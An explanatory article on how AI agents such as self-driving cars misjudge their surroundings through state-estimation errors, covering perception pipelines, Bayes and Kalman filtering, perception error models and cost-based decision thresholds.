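# How AI agents misjudge their surroundings and act on the mistake

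## The claim and the ideas behind it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include self-driving cars, missile-defence systems that can fire without waiting for an order, and programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf. An agent has only indirect evidence about its surroundings, from sensor readings, messages or files. It uses this evidence to estimate what its surroundings are like, then acts on that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the action can do harm even when the agent's goal is sound and its code runs as written.

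A self-driving car might misjudge the position of a vehicle in the next lane by a few metres, change lanes and hit it. A missile-defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and strike back. The collision might kill the people in two cars, while the counterattack could start a nuclear war, but both systems make the same kind of mistake. In both cases, the system misjudges its situation and chooses an action that would have made sense if its estimate had been correct.

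### Where the claim comes from

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give both examples in section 26.3 of their university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reported in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) that 1,200 universities used the textbook and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science.

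Section 26.3 covers six risks of developing AI. Five get a paragraph or two each: people might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or put AI to undesirable uses, and accountability might suffer. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages. The car and the missile-defence system appear there, where Russell and Norvig look for ways a machine could do very great harm, starting with the plainest. This helps to explain why an ordinary motorway accident appears next to a nuclear exchange.

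They ask "whether an AI system poses a bigger risk than traditional software", and look at three sources of risk. An AI system may estimate the state of the world wrongly and so do the wrong thing. Its designers may give it the wrong utility function, the rule that scores how desirable outcomes are. Or learning may lead it to behave in ways nobody intended, even if it behaved well at the start.

The list follows the way the book builds up an agent. Its third edition has a chapter on working out a changing situation from uncertain evidence, another on utility functions and decisions, and a part on learning. Each source of risk is a failure in one of these components. Learning can also cause failures in the other two, because a system may learn to estimate badly or to pursue the wrong thing.

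Russell had been dissatisfied with the field's silence on such matters for some time. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that the textbook's first edition (1995) ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. The argument from three sources is in the third edition, and its section number there doesn't match the fourth edition, which Russell and Norvig rearranged. Chapter 26 is now about robotics. The opening chapter has a short section on the risks and benefits of AI, and a long section on ethics, 28.3, is in a chapter whose title now includes the word "safety".

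### The terms, in one change of lane

Suppose an automated driving system (hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions) is in the middle lane of a motorway and needs to move left. The system is the agent. It can move over now, wait, or change speed and look for another gap.

The state is the set of facts about the environment that matter to this choice. It includes the positions and speeds of the cars in the left lane, and whether one of them is already drifting towards the middle. It can leave out the colour of those cars, because no sensible choice depends on it.

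State estimation means working out the state from incomplete and noisy information. Cameras and radar don't report the true position of every car, so the software has to combine their readings into one picture of the road. A lorry may hide a motorcycle, rain may blur an image, and any reading is slightly out of date by the time the software has processed it.

A state-estimation error is a difference between the agent's estimate of the state and the actual state. If the system estimates that a car is 15 metres behind its rear bumper and the true distance is 5 metres, the error is 10 metres. How much this matters depends on the decision the agent faces. A 10-metre error could make an occupied gap look free when the other car is 5 metres back, but would probably change nothing if that car were 100 metres back and moving at the same speed.

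Engineers also sort errors by direction. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. In the textbook's example, the system detects a car but puts it in the wrong spot. This can lead to either error, because the lane change depends on whether there is a car in the gap. If the system places a car outside the gap when it is actually inside, that is a miss, and the system steers into an occupied space. If it places a distant car in the gap, that is a false alarm, and the system waits for no reason.

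In this lane change, a miss is the more dangerous error. A false alarm mostly just delays the car, though braking hard for an obstacle that does not exist may cause a collision from behind. The main danger in the missile-defence example is a false alarm. RAND, an American policy research organisation, notes that the satellites that detect the hot gases of a launch and the radars that detect missiles in flight are both prone to false alarms. The designers cannot simply require much stronger evidence before the system reports an attack, because missing a real one would also be terrible.

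So far the estimate has been a single position, but an agent can also hold its estimate as a set of probabilities, and these can be wrong even when the agent hasn't missed or invented any object. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, the computer scientist Stefano Ermon gives an example from the same stretch of road. A car has a 0.1 chance of cutting into the lane, but the system puts the chance at 0.01. The system has detected the car and considered that it might cut in, but Ermon warns that a decision based on so low an estimate could be fatal.

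Ermon's example is about what a driver is about to do, which is a forecast, while the misplaced car is about where something is now. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how to test AI agents that manage investment portfolios, treats forecast errors separately because an agent may have an accurate picture of the present and still predict badly from it. A driving system could know the precise position and speed of every car around it and still be wrong about which of them will change lane. The distinction matters to engineers because a better radar may correct a wrong position but do little for a wrong forecast.

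### Errors of fact and errors of aim

Two self-driving cars could each hit a cyclist for different reasons. In the first, the cameras and software fail to register the cyclist. The designers gave great weight to the cyclist's safety, and the car would have braked if it had detected them. The second car's software registers the cyclist's position and speed correctly, but its designers told it to value its own speed over cyclists, so it keeps going.

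The car that fails to register the cyclist makes an error of state estimation, which is an error of fact. The car that registers the cyclist but keeps going is carrying out its designers' error of aim, a wrongly specified utility function.

The two collisions would look the same to a bystander, but the faults behind them need different repairs. One car detected the cyclist but its utility function favored speed, so better cameras would not have helped. A more humane utility function would not have protected the cyclist the other car failed to detect, because a rule about cyclists has no effect when the software's estimate contains none. An investigator therefore needs the car's internal records as well as the wreckage, to find out what the software had estimated when it chose.

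The same separation has a mathematical form. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, the agent's action at time $t$ is

$$A_t = \pi(\hat{b}_t),$$

where $\hat{b}_t$ stands for the agent's estimated beliefs about the state and $\pi$ for its policy, the rule that turns beliefs into actions. The true state does not appear in the formula. It can influence the action only through the beliefs, and if they are wrong, a faultless rule will work on the wrong material. The error of aim has an expression of its own,

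$$\varepsilon_U = U^{*} - \hat{U},$$

the difference between the utility function that ought to guide the agent, $U^{*}$, and the one that its designers gave it, $\hat{U}$. The paper's examples of what a designer may leave out of $\hat{U}$ include regulatory objectives, damage to reputation and tolerance for risk. The framework also allows for a wrong choice when the aim is taken as given: the agent may fall short of the best action because of constraints on its calculations or faults in its implementation. That last kind of failure is the closest of them all to an ordinary software bug.

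Aims are hard to write down, and the difficulty has little to do with sensors. Engineers can write a utility function that minimises the average delay in a particular telecommunications network, but nobody knows how to write one for human flourishing, and it is not clear that a single unambiguous function exists. An error of fact is simpler in at least one respect, because the question of where the cyclist was has a true answer, which someone can usually establish afterwards.

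The distinction between fact and aim is harder to apply in some cases, though it still holds. Suppose the software gives a faint shape at the roadside a 20 per cent chance of being a cyclist, which is a fair reading of the evidence, and the car does not slow down. The estimate contains no obvious mistake. The error, if there was one, is that someone set the probability threshold for braking too high. That threshold reflects a judgement about how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth, and it may be buried in a component that its builders think of as purely perceptual.

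### The authors' qualification, and the question it leaves

Russell and Norvig offer the car and the missile-defence system as examples of risk from AI, but then withdraw much of the claim. They point out that a human could make the same mistake just as easily as a computer, so they do not regard these as really risks of AI systems. People do change lanes into cars they have not noticed, and an officer at a warning screen can mistake a false signal for an attack. Of the three sources of risk, they treat only learning as peculiar to AI.

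They propose a similarly familiar remedy, which is to build the whole system with checks and balances so that one error in state estimation does not pass through it unchecked. Missile warning already works partly this way. According to RAND, the American and Russian systems look for an event that appears on satellite and radar at the same time, and leaders then decide whether to respond.

The qualification is fair, but Russell and Norvig set out to compare AI with traditional software, and they dismiss the risk by comparing AI with people. A mistake that is ordinary for people can still be new to software. A conventional payroll program follows explicit instructions written by its programmers, and it uses the number of hours it is given rather than working it out from a blurred image. If the number is wrong, the fault lies with whoever entered it, since the program forms no picture of the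 world that could be mistaken. Software that has to form such a picture and act on it can make a kind of mistake that used to come mainly from its users.

The comparison with older systems also has practical consequences. When NIST, the American standards agency, was working on a risk framework for AI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) asked whether AI poses fundamentally different risks from the digital systems already at work in places such as power plants. NIST had an elaborate framework for cybersecurity and privacy in those systems, and how much of it NIST could reuse for AI depended on the answer.

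A human could make the same mistake as an agent, but the two may still differ in how often they make it, in which situations, and whether anyone can tell in advance. And when one piece of software drives thousands of cars, they may all share a fault that would otherwise have been limited to one human driver.

Safeguards may be part of the explanation, because people designed most of the existing ones to prevent human mistakes. An article from Harvard Kennedy School gives some examples. Casinos rotate their dealers, who make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. These precautions work because their designers knew roughly where a tired or hurried person would go wrong. They are much less effective against an agent that never tires and makes different kinds of mistakes.

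## How an agent estimates the state of the world

Where an agent goes wrong depends largely on how it estimates the state of the world. In a conventional self-driving car, one set of programs turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, and another uses that list to choose a manoeuvre. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into sensing, perception and driving policy. Each entry in the list gives an object's class, position, orientation and size, and some systems add its speed or whether it is signalling a turn. The driving policy has no other information about the surrounding traffic.

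### From sensor readings to labelled objects

Sensing turns light, laser reflections and radio echoes into data. Cameras produce images. Lidar times the return of laser pulses and produces a 3D cloud of points, while radar gives the distance and speed of whatever reflects its radio waves. Every sensor has a limited range and blind spots, and rain or low sun can degrade its readings. Lidar and radar also do worse on dark or non-reflective surfaces, according to Piazzoni and colleagues. A car's colour can therefore affect whether the software detects it.

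A sensor may also point the wrong way. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* that a mechanical shock or a change of temperature can shift a camera's alignment, which makes every object in its view appear out of place. A shift of 5 degrees makes a car 50 metres away appear more than 4 metres to one side of its true position, which is over a lane's width. In another of their examples, an insect on the lens of a rear camera caused the software that builds a view all round the car to show a giant fly blocking the way.

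The detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, takes the images and point clouds and returns a box around each object. It can miss an object or report one that isn't there, perhaps because the scene differs from its training examples or because two sensors are slightly out of step. Distance and obstruction strongly affect its accuracy. Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore with the true objects already marked. Apollo generally found a larger share of the objects in plain view than of those partly hidden behind something else. An average over both groups can therefore overstate how safe a detector is when objects are partly hidden, for example behind a parked lorry.

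Classification assigns each detected object to a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. A wrong class may do no harm if the self-driving car would stop for either. But if it classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, the software that then forecasts movement will predict that the person is likely to continue along the road, when they might step across it.

### Matching, tracking and forecasting

A detector that processes one image at a time does not link the cars it finds to those in the previous image, so the software has to match the new boxes to the objects already on its list. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The tracker predicts where each known object should be now, then scores every pairing of object and detection, with higher scores for less plausible matches. It rules out pairings that score above a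 limit, a step known as gating, and picks the combination of remaining pairings with the lowest total score. It adds unmatched detections to the list as new objects. An object with no matching detection keeps its predicted position, which is sensible when a car passes behind a lorry but means that the list contains guesses as well as observations.

*Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) attributes identity switches, in which two objects exchange their histories, mainly to wrong matches. Suppose two cars are driving side by side, 3 metres apart, and the tracker swaps them between images taken a tenth of a second apart. Each car then seems to have moved sideways at 30 metres per second. Smoothing would reduce this false movement but not eliminate it. To guard against such swaps, the paper's tracker checks matches by projecting known objects forward in time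 and new detections backward, and by comparing their speeds.

More data does not always make matching easier. *CDKF-Track* (2026) deals with vehicles that pool their detections. The same object may then appear several times, which can cause false matches and broken tracks.

Tracking turns the matched detections into a smoothed position, speed and heading for each object, usually with a measure of uncertainty. It relies on a motion model, such as the assumption that a car will keep its present speed for the next tenth of a second, so the estimate lags when the car brakes or swerves. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a paper from NIST, warns that tracking errors can make a vehicle misread the movements of others, particularly at intersections. A tracker can sometimes make up for a missed detection. For example, the radar-based system looks for echoes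 inside a slightly enlarged box around the object's predicted position and, if it finds enough, uses them to update the track.

The last step is to forecast what other road users will do over the next few seconds. The software uses the tracks, and usually a map, to produce possible paths with a probability for each. The main difficulty is judging what the road users intend to do. In Ermon's example, the system made its error at this step when it underestimated the chance that a car would cut in.

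Processing delays add to the errors from all these steps. Nascimento and colleagues tested delays of about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds in a simulation where other traffic drove at up to 54 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the longer one.

### Bayes' rule and the Bayes filter

Each of these steps can lose information about doubt. If a detector drops a faint shape because its score is slightly too low, the later steps receive the same empty space as they would if there had been nothing there. An agent can avoid some of this loss by keeping a belief state, the probabilities that it assigns to the possible states, and revising it as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

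$$P(x \mid z) = \frac{P(z \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(z)}$$

Here $x$ is a possible state and $z$ is a sensor reading. The prior, $P(x)$, is the probability of the state before the reading, and $P(z \mid x)$ is the probability of that reading if the state is $x$. Dividing by $P(z)$, the overall probability of the reading, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is in the gap on the left. The detector reports a vehicle 90 per cent of the time when one is there, and 5 per cent of the time when the gap is empty. If it reports one, the probability rises to 67 per cent. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to

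$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 per cent. A second image with no report takes it down to 0.12 per cent, provided that the two images are independent evidence. They may not be. If a lorry is hiding a motorcycle, whatever caused the first miss will also cause the second. The second image then adds nothing and the probability should have stayed at 1.2 per cent, about ten times the calculated figure.

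The surroundings also change between readings, so the agent needs a step that accounts for movement. The Bayes filter alternates between predicting and updating. If $b_{t-1}$ is the belief state after the previous reading and $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's last action, the prediction is

$$\bar{b}_t(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(x').$$

For each state $x$, the formula adds up all the ways in which the world could have got there from an earlier state $x'$. This usually spreads the probabilities out, since a car may have moved in several ways. The update applies Bayes' rule to the new reading $z_t$:

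$$b_t(x) = \frac{P(z_t \mid x)\,\bar{b}_t(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(z_t \mid x')\,\bar{b}_t(x')}.$$

The arithmetic is exact, but the filter's estimates are only as good as the motion model, sensor model and starting belief supplied by engineers or training data. If the predicted belief wrongly gives a state zero probability, the mistake is permanent, because multiplying by the evidence leaves the probability at zero, however strongly the sensors point to that state. For example, if a filter's model of a motorway excludes pedestrians, no number of readings can raise the probability that one is standing there.

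### The adjacent lane in numbers

Summing over every possible state is often too slow for a moving car. The Kalman filter avoids this by assuming that movement is linear and that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In one dimension, as the tutorial *Kalman Filter in one dimension* explains, a mean and a variance then describe the whole belief. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error.)

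Call the predicted value $\bar{x}$ and its variance $P$, and the sensor reading $z$ and its variance $R$. The lecture notes *801 Kalman Filter* (2019) give the update in three formulas:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \hat{x} = \bar{x} + K(z - \bar{x}), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P.$$

The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the sensor reading. The estimate moves most of the way when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise, and hardly at all in the opposite case.

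Suppose a self-driving car is checking the vehicle in the next lane. The filter predicts a sideways gap of 3.5 metres between the two vehicles' centre lines, which is the distance if both are in the middle of their lanes. The sensor reads 2.9 metres with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2 metres). The other vehicle has drifted, and the reading is correct.

If the prediction has a variance of 0.25, the gain is 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. The estimate moves from 3.5 to about 2.98 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.19 metres. The new estimate is close to the true gap, and the difference is well within the remaining uncertainty.

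Now suppose the prediction has a variance of only 0.01. The gain drops to 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 3.38 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.09 metres. The true gap is more than five standard deviations away, so by the filter's figures it is practically impossible. If both vehicles are 1.9 metres wide, they have 1 metre of clear space between them, but the filter estimates nearly 1.5 metres.

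A filter can easily become overconfident in this way. For a quantity that does not change, the variance of the estimate after $k$ independent readings is the variance of one reading divided by $k$, so four readings with a variance of 0.04 each reduce it to 0.01. A filter that treats the gap as fixed would therefore reach this state almost at once, and each further reading would count for less. Engineers normally prevent this by adding some variance at every prediction, to allow for movement that the model leaves out. If they add too little, the filter is slow to register a drifting car, and if they add too much, the estimate jumps with every noisy reading.

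A consistency test can make the overconfidence worse. Trackers use such tests to reject stray reflections and detections that belong to some other object. A common one squares the difference between reading and prediction and divides it by the variance that the filter expects for that difference:

$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\bar{x})^2}{P+R}.$$

If the filter's assumptions are correct, 99 per cent of genuine readings give a squared surprise below 6.63, so a tracker might discard anything higher. With the prior variance of 0.25, the reading of 2.9 metres scores 1.24 and passes. With the prior variance of 0.01, it scores 0.36/0.05 = 7.2, and the filter discards the correct reading. The estimate therefore stays at 3.5 metres, whereas without the test it would have moved 12 centimetres in the right direction.

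The filter can keep rejecting correct readings for some time. Suppose it adds 0.001 to the variance of its estimate before each new reading, and the sensor keeps reading 2.9 metres ten times a second. The filter discards the first five readings and accepts the sixth, half a second after the first. Even then, the estimate moves only to about 3.34 metres. A tracker that starts a new object from every unmatched detection might do a little better, since its list could show the same car twice, once in the wrong place and once in the right one.

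Without the test, the tracker would accept every stray echo. But a high score shows only that the prediction and the reading disagree, not which one is wrong. Several readings in a row that are off in the same direction are better evidence that the prediction is wrong, and engineers can make the filter increase its variance when this happens.

### Perception error models

A Kalman filter has a simple description of sensor error built into it, but the errors of a whole perception system are less tidy. To find out how they affect driving, engineers could simulate every camera image and laser reflection. This takes a lot of computing power and still reproduces real sensors imperfectly. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommended a shortcut: describe the errors and leave out the machinery that produces them. In the later version by Piazzoni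 and colleagues, a perception error model takes the true world $W$ and returns

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \mathcal{E}.$$

$\widetilde{W}$ is the perceived world and $\mathcal{E}$ is the error. Both worlds are lists of objects, so the plus sign stands for every difference between them, including a missing car or a misplaced pedestrian. In simulation, the driving policy then responds to $\widetilde{W}$ as it would to real sensor output.

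To estimate the error term, Piazzoni and colleagues compared Apollo's output on nuScenes with the objects actually present. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and sorted objects by how much of each was visible. For each combination, they estimated the typical error in distance and angle. They also estimated how likely a detected object was to stay detected from one moment to the next, and how likely a missed one was to reappear. These probabilities matter because one long gap in detection can be more dangerous than several short ones with the same total length.

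Researchers tested three sets of sensors in simulated traffic, with 500 runs for each scene. When a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car, the version with only a front camera hit the pedestrian or came within a metre of them in 99.2 per cent of runs. The lidar version never did. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar version, but its errors in position were so large that the driving software did not recognise the coming collision. A test that only counted detections would have rated the two about equally. The result covers one front camera and one perception program, so it may not apply to other camera systems.

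Modellers usually sort perception errors by how they behave over time. A missed detection leaves an object off the agent's list of detected objects. Noise scatters readings around the true value, so averaging reduces the error. A bias, such as one from a misaligned camera, pushes every reading the same way, so averaging only increases the filter's confidence in the wrong value. Random jumps are sudden switches between conditions, for instance when a sensor fails or another vehicle blocks the view. Modellers often treat missed detections as jumps between detecting an object and not detecting it.

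Nascimento and colleagues point out that some models of perception error leave out false alarms because they start from the objects that really exist. Their own simulation includes phantom vehicles. In it, a self-driving car crosses a one-way street while five vehicles with right of way approach. Over 18,356 runs, missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, compared with runs that had only ordinary sensor error. Phantom vehicles multiplied them by 2.2 and delays by 1.8. The baseline odds were only about 1 in 100, so most runs with errors still ended safely. But the figure for phantoms shows that false alarms can be dangerous as well as waste time. The simulated car times its crossing to fit between other vehicles, and a phantom may lead it to choose a worse moment.

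### What these errors do to control

Two papers from Loughborough University use error models to ask when a car can still keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, consider missed detections and noise. Yan, Zhang and colleagues added bias in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), where the controller receives

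$$y_k = C_i x_k + D_i w_k + E_i v_k.$$

In this formula, $x_k$ is how far the car is from its intended distance and relative speed at step $k$, $w_k$ is noise and $v_k$ is bias. The index $i$ gives the current condition of the perception system, which switches at random between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead. During a miss, $y_k$ still includes a reading of relative speed but not the distance.

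The car is stable in their sense if the average squared deviation eventually stays below some fixed limit. They prove that it is stable if matrices $P_i$ exist, each a way of measuring the size of the deviation, such that for every condition $i$

$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,A_i^{\top}P_jA_i - P_i < 0.$$

$A_i$ describes how the controlled car's deviation changes in one step, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of jumping from condition $i$ to condition $j$. The stability condition requires the deviation to shrink on average at every step, given the chance of a jump. Noise and bias do not appear in it. They affect how large a deviation remains once the car has settled, while the pattern of missed detections helps determine whether it settles at all. The stability condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a car that fails it may still be stable.

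In simulations, controllers that seem sound with good perception can fail when detections drop out often enough, even though their rules have not changed. In the cruise-control paper, Yan and colleagues compared their own controller with a widely used car-following formula, a rule-based controller and a learned one. The transition rates they chose imply that the car misses the vehicle ahead about 11 per cent of the time in the easier tests. In those tests, all four controllers kept the car stable while the vehicle ahead held a constant speed. In the hardest test, the car misses the vehicle ahead about 43 per cent of the time, and every controller except the new one failed to settle, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. In the later paper's 200 trials, the car missed the vehicle ahead about 40 per cent of the time, and the standard car-following formula again strayed into the collision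 zone.

The new controllers depend on recognizing a miss as it happens, because during a miss they switch to different settings and act on relative speed alone. That is reasonable when a car disappears from the list, but it doesn't help with a car that was never on it. The cruise-control design also assumes that engineers know the rates of missed detection in advance, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that those rates may change with weather, traffic and light. Neither paper included tests on a real vehicle.

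### Driving without an object list

Some self-driving systems skip most of this chain. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network turns camera images and other sensor data into steering and speed, or into a path for the next few seconds. It learns from recorded human driving or from practice in simulation. The network may well encode where the other cars are, since it could hardly drive well otherwise, but that information is spread across many unlabelled internal numbers, and no part of the network has to produce an entry such as "cyclist, 20 metres ahead".

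A network that works directly from images can use cues that an object list discards because its designers made no room for them, such as the wobble of a bicycle or the direction in which a child is looking. But most of the methods described so far need an explicit estimate. Engineers cannot compare a predicted gap with a measured one if the network outputs neither. Nascimento and colleagues argue that their approach also suits end-to-end systems, because distorted perception would still affect the choice of action. However, their method alters the information that passes from perception to control, and a network without that boundary has no obvious place to do this. A tester would have to alter the images instead, which brings back the problem of simulating sensors realistically.

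End-to-end control also makes it harder to tell an error of fact from an error of aim. If an end-to-end car hits a cyclist, its records may contain the images and the steering commands but nothing to show whether the network detected the cyclist. Investigators could remove the cyclist from the images and run the network again. If the steering changes, the network had responded to the cyclist in some way. If it does not change, the network may have failed to detect the cyclist, or detected them and given them no weight. Developers can train the network to produce an object list as well for investigators to read, but the steering may not have depended on that list.

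## How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong action

A self-driving car makes small estimation errors all the time, and most of them do no harm. *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (Jha, 2021) found that random, short-lived faults had an almost negligible effect on a vehicle's safety. It attributed this to "temporal and spatial resiliency", which roughly means that new readings soon replace a bad one and the car usually has some room to spare.

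An error is most dangerous when it changes what the agent does, the new action is harmful, and there is no time to correct it. If a self-driving car on an empty road brakes gently for an obstacle that isn't there, the error has changed its action, but the passengers lose only a few seconds.

Whether a short delay in detecting a pedestrian causes a collision depends on how far away the pedestrian is. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs about 20 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian 40 metres ahead half a second late, it covers 7 metres in that time and can still stop. If the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, the same delay leaves only 18 metres, and the car hits them at about 18 km/h.

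### The threshold for taking a precaution

An error in an agent's probability estimate changes its action only if it moves the estimate past the point where the agent would choose differently. That point depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Suppose a vehicle in the next lane may cut in, and the self-driving car can either yield or go ahead. Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle cuts in. Yielding needlessly costs $C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and going ahead when the vehicle does cut in costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. A car that yields pays only if there was no danger, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. A car that goes ahead pays only if there was, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Yielding is cheaper when

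$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The threshold for yielding depends only on how bad a collision is relative to yielding needlessly. If a collision is 20 times as bad, the agent should yield when the probability of a collision is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

| Probability of a cut-in | Expected cost of yielding | Expected cost of going ahead |
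|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 10.00 |

Suppose the true probability that the vehicle cuts in is 10 per cent, but the car estimates it at 1 per cent. On that estimate, the expected loss is 0.20 for going ahead and 0.99 for yielding, so the car goes ahead. The true expected losses are 2 for going ahead and 0.90 for yielding. (If yielding carries a loss of 1 whether or not the vehicle cuts in, the threshold is 5 per cent and the true losses are 2 and 1.) Nine times out of ten the vehicle doesn't cut in and the wrong decision saves a little time, so a developer who looked only at outcomes might take a long time to notice the error.

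*How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017) reports Ermon's warning about fatal decisions, which uses the same two probabilities, but without stating how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. The error changes what the car does only if the threshold lies between 1 and 10 per cent, which requires a miss to be between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent and the car yields at either probability. A fatal collision is surely at least that bad, but Ermon's error may still matter because $C_{\text{miss}}$ is an average over everything that can follow a cut-in, and often one of the drivers brakes in time.

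When an error does carry the estimate across the threshold $p^{*}$, the expected loss is

$$L = (C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}})\,|p - p^{*}|,$$

where $p$ is the true probability. In the example this is 1.1, the difference between 2 and 0.90. If the car estimates 4.5 per cent when the truth is 5 per cent, it also makes the wrong choice, but the expected loss is only 0.05. If it estimates 10 per cent when the truth is 90 per cent, the error is enormous and the loss is zero, because the car yields either way. The average accuracy of a system's probabilities is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will drive.

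The threshold for acting is low in this example because yielding needlessly does little harm. In the missile-defence example, it has to be far higher because a strike in response to a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### What a single best guess leaves out

The threshold rule needs a probability, but many planners never receive one. Suppose the forecasting software correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle will stay in its lane and a 10 per cent chance that it will cut in. If the software passes on only the most likely outcome, the planner receives "stays in lane" and goes ahead, just as it would if the forecast chance of cutting in were 1 per cent.

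If the part of the system that chooses an action receives only the more likely of two outcomes, the threshold is in effect 50 per cent, whatever the costs. With the costs above, a car facing a 49 per cent chance of a cut-in would go ahead at an expected cost of 9.8, although the expected cost of yielding is about 0.5.

The same thing happens with positions. Suppose the software predicts that two vehicles will pass 2 metres apart, and the error in that prediction is normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the chance that they touch is about 0.003 per cent. If it is 1.5 metres, the chance is about 9 per cent, which is above the 4.8 per cent threshold. A planner that receives only the 2-metre figure cannot distinguish the two cases.

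Engineers have practical reasons for passing on less information. Ermon told Davey that the more variables a model has, the harder it is to find the best decision, and a car has only a fraction of a second to find one. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) write in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that most autonomous vehicles do not capture the uncertainty in what they perceive, even when some of their components produce highly uncertain output.

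In 100 simulated trials described in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), a planner that ignored uncertainty had collisions in 36 per cent. A second planner, which limited the calculated chance of a collision, had collisions in 10 per cent, but 14.2 per cent of the time it could not find a path that met its own limits. A third was given the probabilities of other road users' intentions, the uncertainty in their predicted paths and the uncertainty in the vehicle's own position. It had no collisions and always found a path. The guarantee against collisions depended on all three kinds of information. Even so, 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

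A belief state helps only if its probabilities are reasonably calibrated. Shah and colleagues' planner keeps the car out of any area where another vehicle is likely to be. If that area must contain the other vehicle's position with 95 per cent probability, and the uncertainty is equal in every direction, its radius is about 2.45 standard deviations, before adding the size of the vehicles. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the radius is 1.2 metres. If the software wrongly estimates the standard deviation as 1.5 metres, the radius grows to 3.7 metres, and the planner may treat a free lane as blocked.

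Shah and colleagues compared two forecasting programs built on the same network. One receives only the tracked movements of road users, while the other also receives the probability that each one is a cyclist, a pedestrian or another type of road user. On data that included these class probabilities, the best of five predicted paths was off by an average of 0.63 metres over three seconds with them, compared with 0.72 metres without them. In one simulated scene, the simpler program's poorly calibrated forecasts made the car swerve aggressively to avoid collisions that were not going to happen. The other program also handled complex scenes better in driving tests. However, nuPlan, the benchmark used for those tests, does not supply class probabilities, so the tests provide little evidence about the benefit of passing them on.

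A planner can also prepare for outcomes other than the most likely one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies this idea to road users hidden from view, for example behind a parked lorry. The planner considers both the most likely outcome and a cautious estimate of all the places a hidden road user could reach. It then chooses a speed that suits the most likely outcome but leaves the car a safe fallback if the cautious estimate turns out to matter. The method assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, so it does nothing about a cyclist in plain view whom the detector misses.

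### How errors persist and grow

A brief error may disappear with the next reading, but the software can also prolong it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and other robots, and much of its analysis applies equally to accidental errors. A false reading affects the vehicle's movement only if the software doesn't filter it out when combining data from several sensors or in a later step. Tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one by filling in the gaps. Forecasting then projects the error forward, so a distant phantom object can become a predicted collision close to the car, and the car brakes hard.

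Stale tracks cause the opposite problem. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s goes out of view behind a lorry, and the tracker assumes it will keep that speed. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the track is 6 metres too far ahead after two seconds and 13.5 metres after three. The planner might then plan a path into space the car still occupies.

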